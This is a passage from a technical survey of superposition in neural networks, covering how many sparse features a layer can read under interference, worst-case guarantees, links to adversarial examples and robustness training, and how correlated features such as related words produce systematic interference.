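With the best threshold for each density, the expected number of errors reaches one at about k = 76, compared with 45 at a threshold of 0.5. Errors become as numerous as correct responses at about k = 230 instead of 71. At high densities, however, the best threshold also removes much of the signal. At k = 256 it is above 1, the correct value for an active feature, so the layer misses more than half of the active features. These gains also require setting the threshold for each density, since one that suits 64 active features is too low for 256.

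Li and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for the width. With σ = √(k/d), the highest read among the absent features is about σ√(2 ln m), and the lowest among the active ones is about 1 − σ√(2 ln k). A threshold fits between them if the first is smaller than the second, which requires

d > k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))²

For the running example this gives 62 active features, against 37 from the rule for a threshold of 0.5. (Both are underestimates, since the exact tail probabilities give 76 and 45.) As m becomes very large compared with k, the required width approaches 2k ln m, a quarter of 8k ln m. This is because interference can then cover almost the whole distance from 0 to 1 before causing an error, instead of half of it, and the required width is inversely proportional to the square of that distance. For a given width, the choice of threshold can therefore determine whether a layer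 handles m features or only the fourth root of m.

Li and colleagues also prove that below this width, no method that decides whether each feature is active using only that feature's direction does better. The expected number of errors then grows without limit as the layer gets larger. In their simulations with 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, a layer about 1.6 times as wide as the predicted limit identified every feature correctly on 99% of inputs.

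### Units that compute AND

Networks also have to combine features, for instance to respond when an animal is both black and a dog. Li and colleagues analyse a layer with one unit for every pair of features. Each unit should respond only if both of its features are active. It adds the two reads and compares the total with a threshold. Without interference, the total is the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), so the natural threshold is 1.5.

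They ask how wide the layer must be under two definitions of success. One requires the average number of wrong outputs per input to approach zero, and the other requires the probability of an input with no wrong outputs to approach one. For each definition they consider the threshold of 1.5 and the best threshold. When ln k is negligible compared with ln m, the required widths are the following multiples of k ln m:

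| Requirement | Threshold 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero | 16 | 4 |
| Probability of no wrong outputs approaches one | 8 | 2 |

The factor of 16 comes from the same count as before. The pairs most likely to cause errors have one active and one absent feature, and there are about k × m of them. Their two reads should total 1, and an error occurs if interference adds 0.5. The total has a variance of 2k/d, so each pair fails with probability roughly exp(−d/(16k)). The expected number of failures falls below one when d exceeds 16k ln(km), which is close to 16k ln m if k is small.

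The factor of 8 comes from using the extreme reads rather than counting pairs. The k × m pairs combine only k active reads with about m absent ones, so the highest total is the highest active read plus the highest absent read, about 1 + σ(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m)). Keeping this below 1.5 requires a width of 4k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))², which approaches 8k ln m. Counting pairs treats them as k × m separate opportunities for an error, although one unusual absent read appears in k pairs.

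Raising the threshold from 1.5 towards 2 divides both numbers by four, for the same reason as with single features. Pairs with both features active are relatively rare, so the threshold can sit close to 2, which leaves a margin of almost 1 against false outputs. An input has no errors only if the highest total from a mixed pair stays below the lowest total from two active features, which is about 2 − 2σ√(2 ln k). The required width is then k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))², which approaches 2k ln m as m grows.

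At realistic sizes, the four requirements are much closer together than the multiples 16, 8, 4 and 2 would make them. In the running example, the simplified multiples would allow 18, 37, 74 and 148 active features, while the full formulas allow 15, 17, 23 and 24. With k around 20, ln k is about 3 and ln m about 14, so the terms that disappear in the limit are still large. When ln k and ln m are nearly equal, all four requirements become 32k ln k.

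A network could also identify the single features first and combine the cleaned-up results in a later step. This needs only enough width to read single features, which allows 62 active features in the running example instead of 24. The advantage disappears as m grows relative to k. Units that compute OR need more width than units that compute AND, because high reads from two absent features can add up to a false response. With the best threshold, they need up to nine times as much.

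### Few expected errors and no errors

Processing an input without errors requires only half the width needed to keep the average number of errors small, even though it sounds like the stricter requirement. The average can be large because of inputs that almost never occur.

If a network stores m = 1 trillion features in a width of 8k ln m, and we ignore the slowly varying factors in the Gaussian tail, a given active feature reads 0.25 too high with a probability of about m^(−1/4), or one in a thousand. On those inputs, an absent partner needs to read only 0.25 to push the pair over the threshold, and about m^(3/4), or a billion, of the absent features read that high. Each active feature therefore accounts for an average of a million wrong outputs per input, although it takes part in such a failure on only one input in a thousand. Reducing this average to zero requires extra width that makes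 no difference to most inputs.

Simulations by Li and colleagues show the same separation. With 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, a threshold of 1.5 and a width 20% above the predicted transition, 96% of simulated inputs had no wrong outputs, but the exact average was 2.3 wrong outputs per input. In a deliberately extreme case with 1,024⁶⁴ stored features, none of the 4,096 simulated inputs had a wrong output, but the exact average was about 3 × 10¹⁹ per input.

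Averages measured on samples are unreliable for the same reason. In one simulation with a better threshold, the sample average was 0.063 wrong outputs, with a standard error of 0.011, but the true average was 0.33. The sample contained too few of the rare inputs that cause most of the errors.

The share of outputs that are wrong is an even weaker test. Li and colleagues prove that this share approaches zero whenever d grows faster than k. This condition has no logarithmic factor and doesn't depend on the number of stored features. In one of their simulated layers, at least one output was wrong on 85% of inputs, and wrong outputs averaged 427. The share of wrong outputs was still less than 10⁻²¹ because the layer had a unit for every pair of a trillion features.

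## The view that overlaps can line up

The square-root law depends on contributions of opposite sign cancelling. In the running example, an absent feature overlaps positively with about half of the other 999,999 features. If every active feature comes from that half, nothing cancels, and interference grows in proportion to k.

At typical overlaps, 32 such features are enough to reach the threshold, whereas typical random interference reaches it only with 1,024. Even fewer are needed if the active features are the ones with the largest overlaps. The seven largest of a million random overlaps add up to about 0.497 on average and the eight largest to 0.56, so eight active features are enough to cause a false activation at a typical absent feature. The 64 largest add up to about 4.1, whereas 64 features picked at random typically produce interference of 0.125.

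Negative overlaps cause missed features in the same way. An active feature of strength 1 falls to the threshold when 32 others each overlap with it by −1/64.

### Guarantees for every set of active features

A layer whose width is of order k log m reads almost every set of k features correctly, but the exceptions include the aligned sets. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how wide a layer must be to have no exceptions. They require every read to be within ε of its correct value whenever at most k features are active, with strengths anywhere between −1 and 1. A width of order k² log m is enough, and they prove that no linear readout can meet this requirement with a much smaller width.

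The proof that this width is enough ignores cancellation altogether. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features of strength at most 1 contribute less than k × ε/k = ε, even if all the signs agree. It remains to find m directions with overlaps that small. Garg and colleagues use random directions whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d. Two of these overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). Adding this up over all pairs and setting μ = ε/k shows that the directions work with probability at least 1 − δ if

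d = (2k²/ε²) × (2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

The k² appears because the permitted overlap shrinks as 1/k, while the overlap of random directions shrinks only as 1/√d. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows four active features in the running example, compared with 37 under the corresponding rule for almost every set.

Four is pessimistic, since the proof treats every overlap as if it were the largest one in the layer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for features that are either on or off. The threshold for a feature has to lie above its highest possible read when it is absent, which is the sum of its k most positive overlaps. It also has to lie below the lowest possible read when the feature is present, which is 1 minus the sum of the k − 1 most negative overlaps, taken without their signs. A suitable threshold exists if and only if

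(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, without sign) < 1

For a typical feature in the running example, the left-hand side is about 0.92 at k = 7 and 1.06 at k = 8. A few of the million features have unusually large overlaps and fail at k = 7, so the guarantee for the whole layer holds up to about six active features. For sets of active features chosen at random, the expected number of false activations reaches one only at about k = 45.

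The test is simplest for equiangular tight frames, where all overlaps have the same size. In the earlier example of 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7. With any three features active, the readout is at most 3/7 for an absent feature and at least 5/7 for an active one, so a threshold between those values always separates them. With four active, the readout can be 4/7 for either kind, so the limit is three. The earlier input with six active features, which a threshold of 6/7 separated correctly, was a favourable case.

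For more than d + 1 features arranged in this way, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the largest guaranteed k is ⌊⌈√(d(m − 1)/(m − d))⌉/2⌋, or about √d/2 when m is much larger than d. A million features in 4,096 dimensions with all overlaps at the Welch bound would tolerate any set of up to 32 active features, if such an arrangement exists. The limit is halved because interference can act in two directions, and some feature always has enough positive overlaps to cause a false activation and enough negative ones to be missed. With exactly d + 1 features, all the overlaps can be negative, which makes false activations impossible. This is the case for the three colours in a plane, where the limit is two, equal to 1/(overlap) rather than half of it.

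For Gaussian directions, the same paper proves that the guaranteed k is at least of order √(d/log m) and at most of order √d. The constants are loose, so at the size of the running example the theorem only places the guaranteed k between 2 and 215.

### Why a better linear readout doesn't help much

So far, the layer has used the same direction to store and read each feature, but a network can use a different direction for each task. Garg and colleagues give feature i a representation vector aᵢ, which the feature adds to the activations, and a probe vector bᵢ, which the next layer uses to read it. Feature j then contributes to the reading of feature i in proportion to bᵢ·aⱼ. In their illustration, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal, but both features can be read perfectly because each probe vector is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector.

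They also construct layers in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, as do all the probes, and every read is still accurate. A researcher who measured only the angles between representation vectors would wrongly expect severe interference. Such layouts need long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's representation, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

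This extra freedom still doesn't remove the k². Garg and colleagues prove this by supposing the layer is narrower and then finding an aligned set.

1. Write all the values bᵢ·aⱼ in a table with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each feature has to be readable when it is the only one active. The table's rank, which counts its independent rows, is at most d.
2. A theorem that Alon proved in 2003 states that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed ε/k in size.
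3. One such entry does little harm, so they apply the theorem separately to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. Each group must contain at least one pair with an entry above ε/k.
4. Draw a line between every such pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, gives the minimum number of lines needed for every group of this size to contain one. That number is so large that at least one feature must have 2k entries above ε/k in its row.
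5. These 2k entries can have either sign, but at least k of them must share one. When those k features are active, their contributions add up to more than ε, and the read is wrong.

In the running example with k = 10, each group has about 24,000 features. If the layer were too narrow, some feature would have 20 large entries in its row, and at least 10 of them would have the same sign. The argument gives a contradiction at any width below the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k), which differs from the sufficient width only by logarithmic factors. The argument also requires m to be large compared with k³/ε², which is a mild condition when inputs are sparse.

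A bias shifts all the reads of a feature by the same amount, and a nondecreasing activation function such as ReLU cannot reverse their order. If a feature reads higher on some input where it is absent than on another where it is present, adding a bias and a ReLU therefore cannot make it read higher on the input where it is present. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for on-or-off features with any choice of thresholds, so a threshold can improve the constant but not the growth with k.

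A nonlinear decoder can do much better. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every set of k features exactly. The decoder finds the list of strengths with the smallest total size among those that would produce the observed activation vector. Doubling k roughly doubles the width this decoder needs but roughly quadruples the width a linear readout needs. At widths between the two, the activation vector contains enough information to identify an aligned set, and only the one-step read fails. However, the decoder's search takes many steps and handles all the features jointly, which a single layer of separate reads cannot do.

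### Adversarial inputs

Worst-case sets of features matter most when someone is looking for them. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested in their work on toy models that superposition could help explain these failures, because many slight changes to unrelated features can add up when the network reads a single feature.

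The arithmetic makes this plausible. The squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about 244 in the running example. If the strengths of the other features can move slightly up or down, a combined change of length η can shift the read by up to η√244, or 15.6η. A length of 0.032 is enough to reach the threshold, although it changes the average feature by only about 0.00003. Changes to an image's pixels may not reach this upper limit, because they move many features together and nobody can set each one independently.

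Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection in the toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on inputs that ranged from having every feature present to having a tenth of them. Sparser inputs lead the model to store more features. For each model, they measured how much a perturbation 10% as long as the average input increased the error, and compared the result with a model that had no superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of stored features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the type of perturbation that Elhage and colleagues had used.

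The models in this comparison also received different inputs, which could affect vulnerability directly. Gorton and Lewis expect that effect to work against their result, since fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open for a perturbation to pass through. A bigger difficulty is that vulnerability dips sharply at the density where the model arranges its features in opposite pairs, even though it has more features per dimension there than some more vulnerable models do. In an opposite pair, the only large overlap is negative, and a ReLU removes the interference this overlap causes at an absent feature. The dip suggests that the signs and arrangement of the overlaps matter as well as the number of features.

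Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied perturbations to the inputs of a small classifier. The classifier receives several pieces of evidence for each class and must pick the class with the most. The evidence passes through a layer with a third as many dimensions as classes, so the class directions overlap. The correct answer can be computed for any perturbed input, so the researchers could tell a real mistake from a change in the input's true class. They used the overlaps alone to derive the perturbation that would most favour a given wrong class, then compared it with those that a standard search found.

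| Classes | Dimensions | Similarity of found and predicted perturbations | Similarity for random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

A similarity of 1 would mean identical directions. The match is close, but this classifier has no nonlinear step before its output, so its weights determine the best perturbation and a good search has to land near it. The results on transfer are more informative. Perturbations made for one network often fool another, and in these synthetic tests the success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They also report the predicted structure in image classifiers, though they had inserted a narrow layer before the output in most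 of them.

Gorton and Lewis counted the active features in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on 100,000 images per condition. To identify the features, they used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of candidate features and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. They perturbed images with two methods, one that takes a single step and a stronger one that takes repeated steps.

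| Part of the network | Ordinary images | One-step perturbation | Repeated perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The increase in active features in stage 4 under the repeated method is what one would expect if the perturbation worked by activating many interfering features. But the count doesn't show whether their contributions have the same sign. If the signs were random, going from 126 to 351 active features would increase typical interference by only 67%. Aligned contributions could increase it far more, but testing for alignment would require comparing the direction of each contribution. An autoencoder may also use extra features just because perturbed activations are unlike the ones it learned from.

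### Does robustness training reduce superposition?

If overlaps cause adversarial vulnerability, training a network to resist perturbations should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis tested this in the toy model by training on an equal mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs, and the resulting models stored fewer features per dimension at a given density. When they compared one ordinary model and one robust model in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model. Many robust models also resisted perturbations better than expected from their amount of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of the overlaps matters.

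Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, so they used the autoencoders' reconstruction error as a substitute, reasoning that more features in superposition are harder to reconstruct from a fixed number of active ones. The error was consistently lower for networks trained against larger perturbations. Gorton and Lewis say they have no explanation for this other than reduced superposition. But robust networks may discard fine detail, which would leave fewer features to reconstruct, and they may discard it for reasons other than overlap. The experiment also tests only whether changing robustness changes superposition, because nobody has a way to change a real network's superposition and observe what happens to its robustness.

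In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) report results that contradict the simple prediction. They also start from a sparse autoencoder, but count "effective features" using each feature's share of total activation, pᵢ. The count is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which equals 100 when 100 features have equal shares and is lower when a few of them dominate. They divide this count by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

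Bereska and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier against perturbations of increasing size. On tasks with two classes, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice the original. On tasks with ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. The change also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. The researchers propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist perturbations, while one without it drops features.

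This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish a thousand ImageNet classes and probably had little capacity to spare. But the two groups used different proxies for superposition, and Bereska and colleagues list patterns that their account doesn't explain. In some three-class tasks, mild robustness training increased the number of features, while stronger training reduced it below the starting point. Some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones, although the account predicts they should have more.

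These findings rule out the claim that a network must reduce superposition to become robust. They are compatible with the narrower claim that perturbations exploit overlaps, because a count of effective features doesn't show which features overlap or whether each overlap is positive or negative.

Robustness training may instead reduce superposition only as a side effect. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the toy experiment with 30 strong features (strengths up to 6) and 70 weak ones (up to 0.2). The robust model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four densities tested, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at the two sparsest. According to Elimadi, the robust model drops features that a perturbation can easily overwrite, and superposition falls because fewer features remain.

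The result is clear, but the set-up makes it likely. The perturbations in training were a tenth as long as an average input, or about five to seven times the full strength of a weak feature in these data. A perturbation of that size can overwrite a weak feature whether or not the feature's direction overlaps with any other. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the ones the model kept, but the formula for harmful interference compares the 20 neurons with one another instead of the 100 features, so the figures don't support the claim.

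### How often do overlaps line up by chance?

A defender of the random-walk view can accept all the worst-case theorems and reply that aligned sets are extremely rare. With 32 features active in the running example, a random set has about a 1 in 130 million chance of pushing a given absent feature over the threshold. With eight active, the interference would have to be 11 times its typical size to cross it. Of the roughly 2.5 × 10⁴³ ways to choose eight features from a million, only a tiny fraction cause an error at a given read.

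The share of sets is a useful guide only if inputs activate features at random. Real inputs activate some combinations repeatedly, so a combination that is one in a trillion among all possible sets can still be common in the data. For example, documents about sailing activate many of the same features. If 32 of those features overlap positively with an absent one, the layer makes the same error on every such document.

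Errors of this kind raise the average loss when they occur during training, so training discourages them. It does not discourage errors from combinations of features that are missing from its data. Gorton and Lewis describe ordinary training as minimising average interference, and robustness training as minimising the worst interference that an unusual input can cause. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an adversary can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. A trained network could therefore have fewer aligned sets than expected by chance on familiar inputs, but no protection against them on other inputs. How much training reduces aligned sets on familiar inputs depends on where it places features that tend to occur together.

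## The view that learned correlations make interference systematic

"December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same article. If a network stores the two words along directions that overlap positively, each word raises the value the network reads for the other, mostly on inputs where both are present. On the third view, training produces many such overlaps, so interference on ordinary inputs has a predictable sign and part of it adds to the correct answer.

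### A mean that grows with k

The random-walk formula assumes that feature i's overlaps with the active features average zero. Suppose they average c̄ instead. With k active features of strength 1, the interference then has a mean of kc̄, and its mean square is

k/d + k(k − 1)c̄²

The second term comes from the cross terms, which now average c̄² instead of zero. The systematic part of the interference, kc̄, grows in proportion to k, while the random part still grows as √(k/d). The two are equal when k = 1/(dc̄²).

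In the running example, with a mean overlap of 0.002, the systematic and random parts of the interference are equal near k = 61 active features, where each is about 0.12. With 250 active features, the systematic part alone reaches the threshold of 0.5, while the random part is 0.25.

A mean overlap of 0.002 would be easy to overlook because it is only an eighth of the typical overlap size, 1/64. If every overlap had a magnitude of exactly 1/64, this mean would make 56% of them positive instead of 50%. Adding it to overlaps that otherwise average zero would raise the mean squared overlap by less than 2%. Liu and colleagues found that the mean squared overlap falls roughly as 1/d in language models, but this doesn't rule out a systematic part of this size.

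A bias can cancel a mean that is the same on every input, but the features that overlap with feature i come and go. For fixed directions, the variance of the interference across inputs is

Σⱼ cⱼ² Var(xⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ₗ cⱼcₗ Cov(xⱼ, xₗ)

where Var is the variance of one feature's strength and Cov is the covariance of two. Independent features would produce only the first sum. The second is positive when features that occur together also overlap with feature i in the same direction.

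For example, let 64 features each overlap with feature i by +1/64, and let each be active on 10% of inputs. Their mean interference is 0.1 whether or not they occur together. If they occur independently, the interference typically varies by about 0.04 around that mean. If they always occur together, the interference is 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and its variance is 64 times as large. No fixed bias can remove this variation. The interference supports the correct read if feature i is also present on that tenth of the inputs, but causes a false activation on every one of them if feature i is absent.

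### Correlated inputs and the arrangement of features

If correlations in the data determine the overlaps, networks that start from different random weights should arrive at similar arrangements. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests this on the kind of small classifier that Stevinson and colleagues used to study perturbations. The researchers trained ten networks on each type of input, listed the overlaps between all pairs of classes in each network, and correlated the lists across networks.

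| Classes | Dimensions | Uncorrelated inputs | Classes correlated in pairs | Correlations across all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

When inputs are uncorrelated, each network learns a largely different arrangement, as the random-walk view suggests. When inputs are correlated across all classes, the data largely determine which classes overlap and with what sign. Correlations within pairs constrain the arrangement much less, perhaps because they don't determine how one pair should lie relative to another.

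### Words from the same articles

These results show that interference can be systematic, but not that it can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether it helps a model trained on text, with words as the features. They started from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after discarding common ones such as prepositions. Each input records, as a 1 or a 0, whether each of these words occurs anywhere in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The researchers trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on about 1.6 million of these "bags of words".

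The directions in this model need not have length 1, so a word that is present adds ‖wᵢ‖² (the squared length of its direction) rather than 1 to its own read.

Interference helps most when the data are low-rank, meaning that a few patterns account for every combination of features that occurs. In the simplest case, two words always appear together. One dimension can represent both if each word has the value 1/√2 along it. Each word then contributes 1/2 to its own readout and 1/2 to the other's, so both readouts are 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent.

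The same holds for many features. If the data contain at most d independent patterns, the best model without a ReLU reads every feature exactly, and therefore

interference at feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

The interference is proportional to the signal and supplies whatever the feature's own contribution lacks. At an absent feature, it is zero.

Real text is only approximately low-rank, but Prieto and colleagues expect training to favour the low-rank solution when the layer is narrow and training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A layer that relies on a ReLU to remove interference needs directions of length close to 1, so the squared lengths of its m directions add up to about m. In the low-rank solution they add up to only d. With the low-rank solution at a width of 200, the average word in the bag-of-words model would contribute 2% of its own read, and other words would supply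 the rest.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of width using 12 synthetic features correlated like the months, so that neighbours in the cycle tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the model with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as a model without one did. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own orthogonal direction.

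The word models behaved similarly. At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clusters. These weakened at a width of 800, but adding weight decay brought them back. In a model 1,000 dimensions wide, the months formed a circle that matched how often they occur together in the text. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder without a ReLU explained 98% of the variance in their values.

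"Christmas" lies near the months and other words that occur with it. When it is the only word in the input, the model outputs 0.2 for it instead of 1. "December" and "day" raise that output when they are also present, and interference brought the output closer to 1 on 81% of the held-out inputs containing "Christmas". The effect is stronger for "Beatles", which the model hardly reconstructs alone, though it explains more than half of the word's variance in context.

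Related features can also end up close together without being read well. Prieto and colleagues found that even words for which the model explained less than 30% of the variance formed meaningful clusters. A circular arrangement can also arise without correlations. Networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) arrange numbers in circles, although no two numbers in the researchers' data were correlated. These networks represent the sine and cosine of an angle, and plotting the numbers by those two values produces the circle.

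### What the ReLU still removes

An article can mention December, carols and snow without containing the word "Christmas". These related words still raise the model's readout for "Christmas", so the model uses a negative bias and a ReLU to prevent a false activation. The bias can be large enough to cancel the contribution from the related words alone or from "Christmas" alone, but not from both together. This is why "Beatles" can produce almost no output alone but a clear output among related words.

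Some of this interference cancels because the overlaps have different signs. "December" contributes positively to "Christmas", but when all the months are present, their contributions almost cancel, so an article that lists the whole year doesn't falsely activate "Christmas".

The bias that prevents false activations also lowers the output for "Christmas" in an unusual context. One drawback of systematic interference is therefore a weaker output for words that are correct but unexpected.

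In one model 800 dimensions wide, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recoverable if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. A linear decoder was enough for 522 of the most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Related words may still help recover many of the 4,073, as they do for "Beatles", but most of the words that the model represents well also depend on the ReLU's filtering.

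### Features that alternate and features that occur together

Other researchers expect training to keep co-occurring features apart. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of interference between a pair of features. Alternating interference arises when only one feature is active, and the layer has to determine which. Simultaneous interference arises when both are active, and the layer has to distinguish two features at normal strength from one that is unusually strong.

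In the pentagon described earlier, an absent feature next to an active one has a reading of 0.31, which a threshold can remove. When two neighbouring features are both active, each has a reading of 1.31, and the next layer has to treat 1.31 the same as 1 while still distinguishing 1 from 0.31. Gurnee and colleagues argue that standard activation functions handle this second case much less well than the first.

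The two kinds also differ in frequency. If two independent features each occur on 0.1% of inputs, exactly one of them is present on about 0.2% of inputs, but both are present on only one input in a million. In general, alternating interference is proportional to the features' probability and simultaneous interference to its square. The benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to its probability, so for rare, independent features the harm from simultaneous interference becomes negligible by comparison. But if the features are correlated, so that the second is present on 30% of the inputs that contain the first, both are present 300 times as often as if they were independent.

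According to Gurnee and colleagues, toy models seem to represent correlated features with little or no overlap, and to allow more overlap between features that rarely occur together. Phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors" are an extreme case, because a given word can complete only one of them. A layer could store a very large number of such phrases, and they would add at most one to the number of features active at any word.

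Prieto and colleagues find positive overlaps between the features that a model would separate under this account. The difference comes partly from the data. In the correlated examples that Elhage and colleagues studied, every pattern carried a substantial share of the variance, so a model that merged two correlated features into a shared direction would lose the information that distinguishes them. Text has a few strong patterns and many weak ones, so a model loses less by ignoring the weak ones.

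The length of the directions matters too. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, work out how one small training step changes the overlap between two features that are active together. Their model uses the same directions for storing and reading, and has no bias. Let both features have the same strength, let s be the squared length of each direction, and let c be the overlap between the corresponding unit vectors. Their formula then leaves the overlap unchanged when

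s(1 + c) = 1

The left-hand side is the feature's own contribution, s, plus its partner's, sc. If the directions have length 1, the condition requires c = 0, and training pushes the two features towards orthogonality. If s is 0.8, the condition requires an overlap of +0.25, which contributes the missing 0.2. A positive overlap therefore corrects the readout when neither feature can be read in full on its own, but otherwise adds error.

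### Overlap weighted by use

An overlap between two features has no effect on an input unless both are active, if the layer reads only active features. Costa and Tolooshams therefore define the *effective interference* between two features as the product of three quantities:

overlap × how often both are active × average product of their strengths when they are

Two features that never occur together have an effective interference of zero, however large their overlap. When feature strengths are never negative, effective interference that isn't zero has the same sign as the overlap. Positive interference is called constructive because the two contributions lengthen the combined activation vector, and negative interference is called destructive because they shorten it.

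To measure it, Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The layer has 768 dimensions, and each autoencoder had 16,384 features, about 40 of them active at a time. In the most constrained versions, which had no bias and used unit-length directions for both storing and reading, squared overlap across the whole dictionary increased during training, while squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Features that were often active together had become nearly orthogonal, and the growing overlaps were mostly between features that were rarely active together. Measuring only the geometry would therefore have wrongly suggested that interference was getting worse.

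The result changed when the autoencoder had a bias, adjustable reading strengths or separate directions for reading. Features that were often active together could then keep positive overlaps. With separate reading directions, constructive and destructive interference together amounted to about 40–50% of the average squared length of the rebuilt activation vector. After the two partly cancelled, net constructive interference of about 15–25% remained.

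If directions were random, the two kinds together would total about 112% for 40 equally strong features in 768 dimensions, and the net would average zero. Unequal strengths could explain the smaller total, since a few strong features would then dominate, but not the positive net. For equally strong features, a net of 15–25% corresponds to a mean overlap of about 0.005 to 0.009 between features that are active together. The other 39 active features would then add a systematic 0.18 to 0.33 to each active feature's read, compared with a random part of about 0.23. By this estimate, the two parts are already similar in size at the density of these autoencoders.

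The estimate describes the features that an autoencoder finds, which may differ from those the network uses. All the versions were trained on the same activations, yet the most constrained ones had much smaller net interference. They also rebuilt the activations less accurately. In one type of autoencoder, the most constrained version left 11.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.3% for the version with separate reading directions. This gives some reason to prefer the less constrained description.

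Autoencoders can also create overlaps of their own. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a test of this on a toy model whose true features were known, with correlations of +0.4 and −0.4 between some of them. In that test, an autoencoder that allowed too few active features mixed the correlated ones together according to the sign of their correlation. Such mixing would make co-occurring features appear to overlap positively even if they didn't in the network.

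Costa and Tolooshams point out that a longer activation vector can be closer to the correct one or further from it, so constructive interference can reduce the error or increase it.

Their results on biases show how a layer can offset the systematic part of the interference. If a feature receives positive interference whenever it is active, a negative bias can subtract the average amount. The autoencoders' learned biases closely matched this prediction, particularly in two of the four types. But a bias corrects only the average, and the actual interference on each input varies with which other features are active.

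### Familiar and unfamiliar combinations

The benefit of a learned arrangement depends on the combinations that it was trained on. Suppose the running example stores "Christmas" with an own contribution of 0.8. A thousand related features each add 0.02 to its read on average, and the others average zero. On a typical input about Christmas, 100 other features are active and ten of them are related, so the mean contribution per active feature is 0.002, as before. Different sets of 100 features then have very different effects:

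| Active features related to "Christmas", of 100 | Systematic interference | Average read if "Christmas" is present | Average read if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (familiar context) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0 (unrelated context) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50 (unusual concentration) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

In each case the random part is about 0.14, slightly less than the usual 0.16 because the direction for "Christmas" is shorter. A threshold set by training for the familiar context would be about 0.6, halfway between the two reads. The layer would then err on about 0.2% of familiar inputs, whether or not the word was present. In the unrelated context it would miss the word about 8% of the time, even though the interference there is smaller. With 50 related features active and the word absent, it would almost always activate falsely.

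Even in the familiar context, a full-length direction with no systematic overlaps would do better, with an error rate of about 0.07% at a threshold of 0.5. Within one context, the related features raise the read by the same amount whether or not the word is present. Only the word's own contribution separates the two cases, and here it is 0.8 instead of 1. The related features are mainly evidence of how likely the word is, which is most useful when a layer is too narrow, or weight decay too strong, for each feature to have a full-length direction. This fits the finding that the clusters weaken in wider models without weight decay.

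The bag-of-words experiments support the claim that interference helps on familiar combinations of words, since the held-out inputs came from the same collection of articles as the training data. They don't measure how much it hurts on unfamiliar combinations, although Prieto and colleagues note that interference will align less well with the signal when the correlations differ from those in training. The contributions of the twelve months to "Christmas" nearly cancel because the training text contains many passages that mention several months. A new combination of related words could have equally large contributions with nothing to cancel them.

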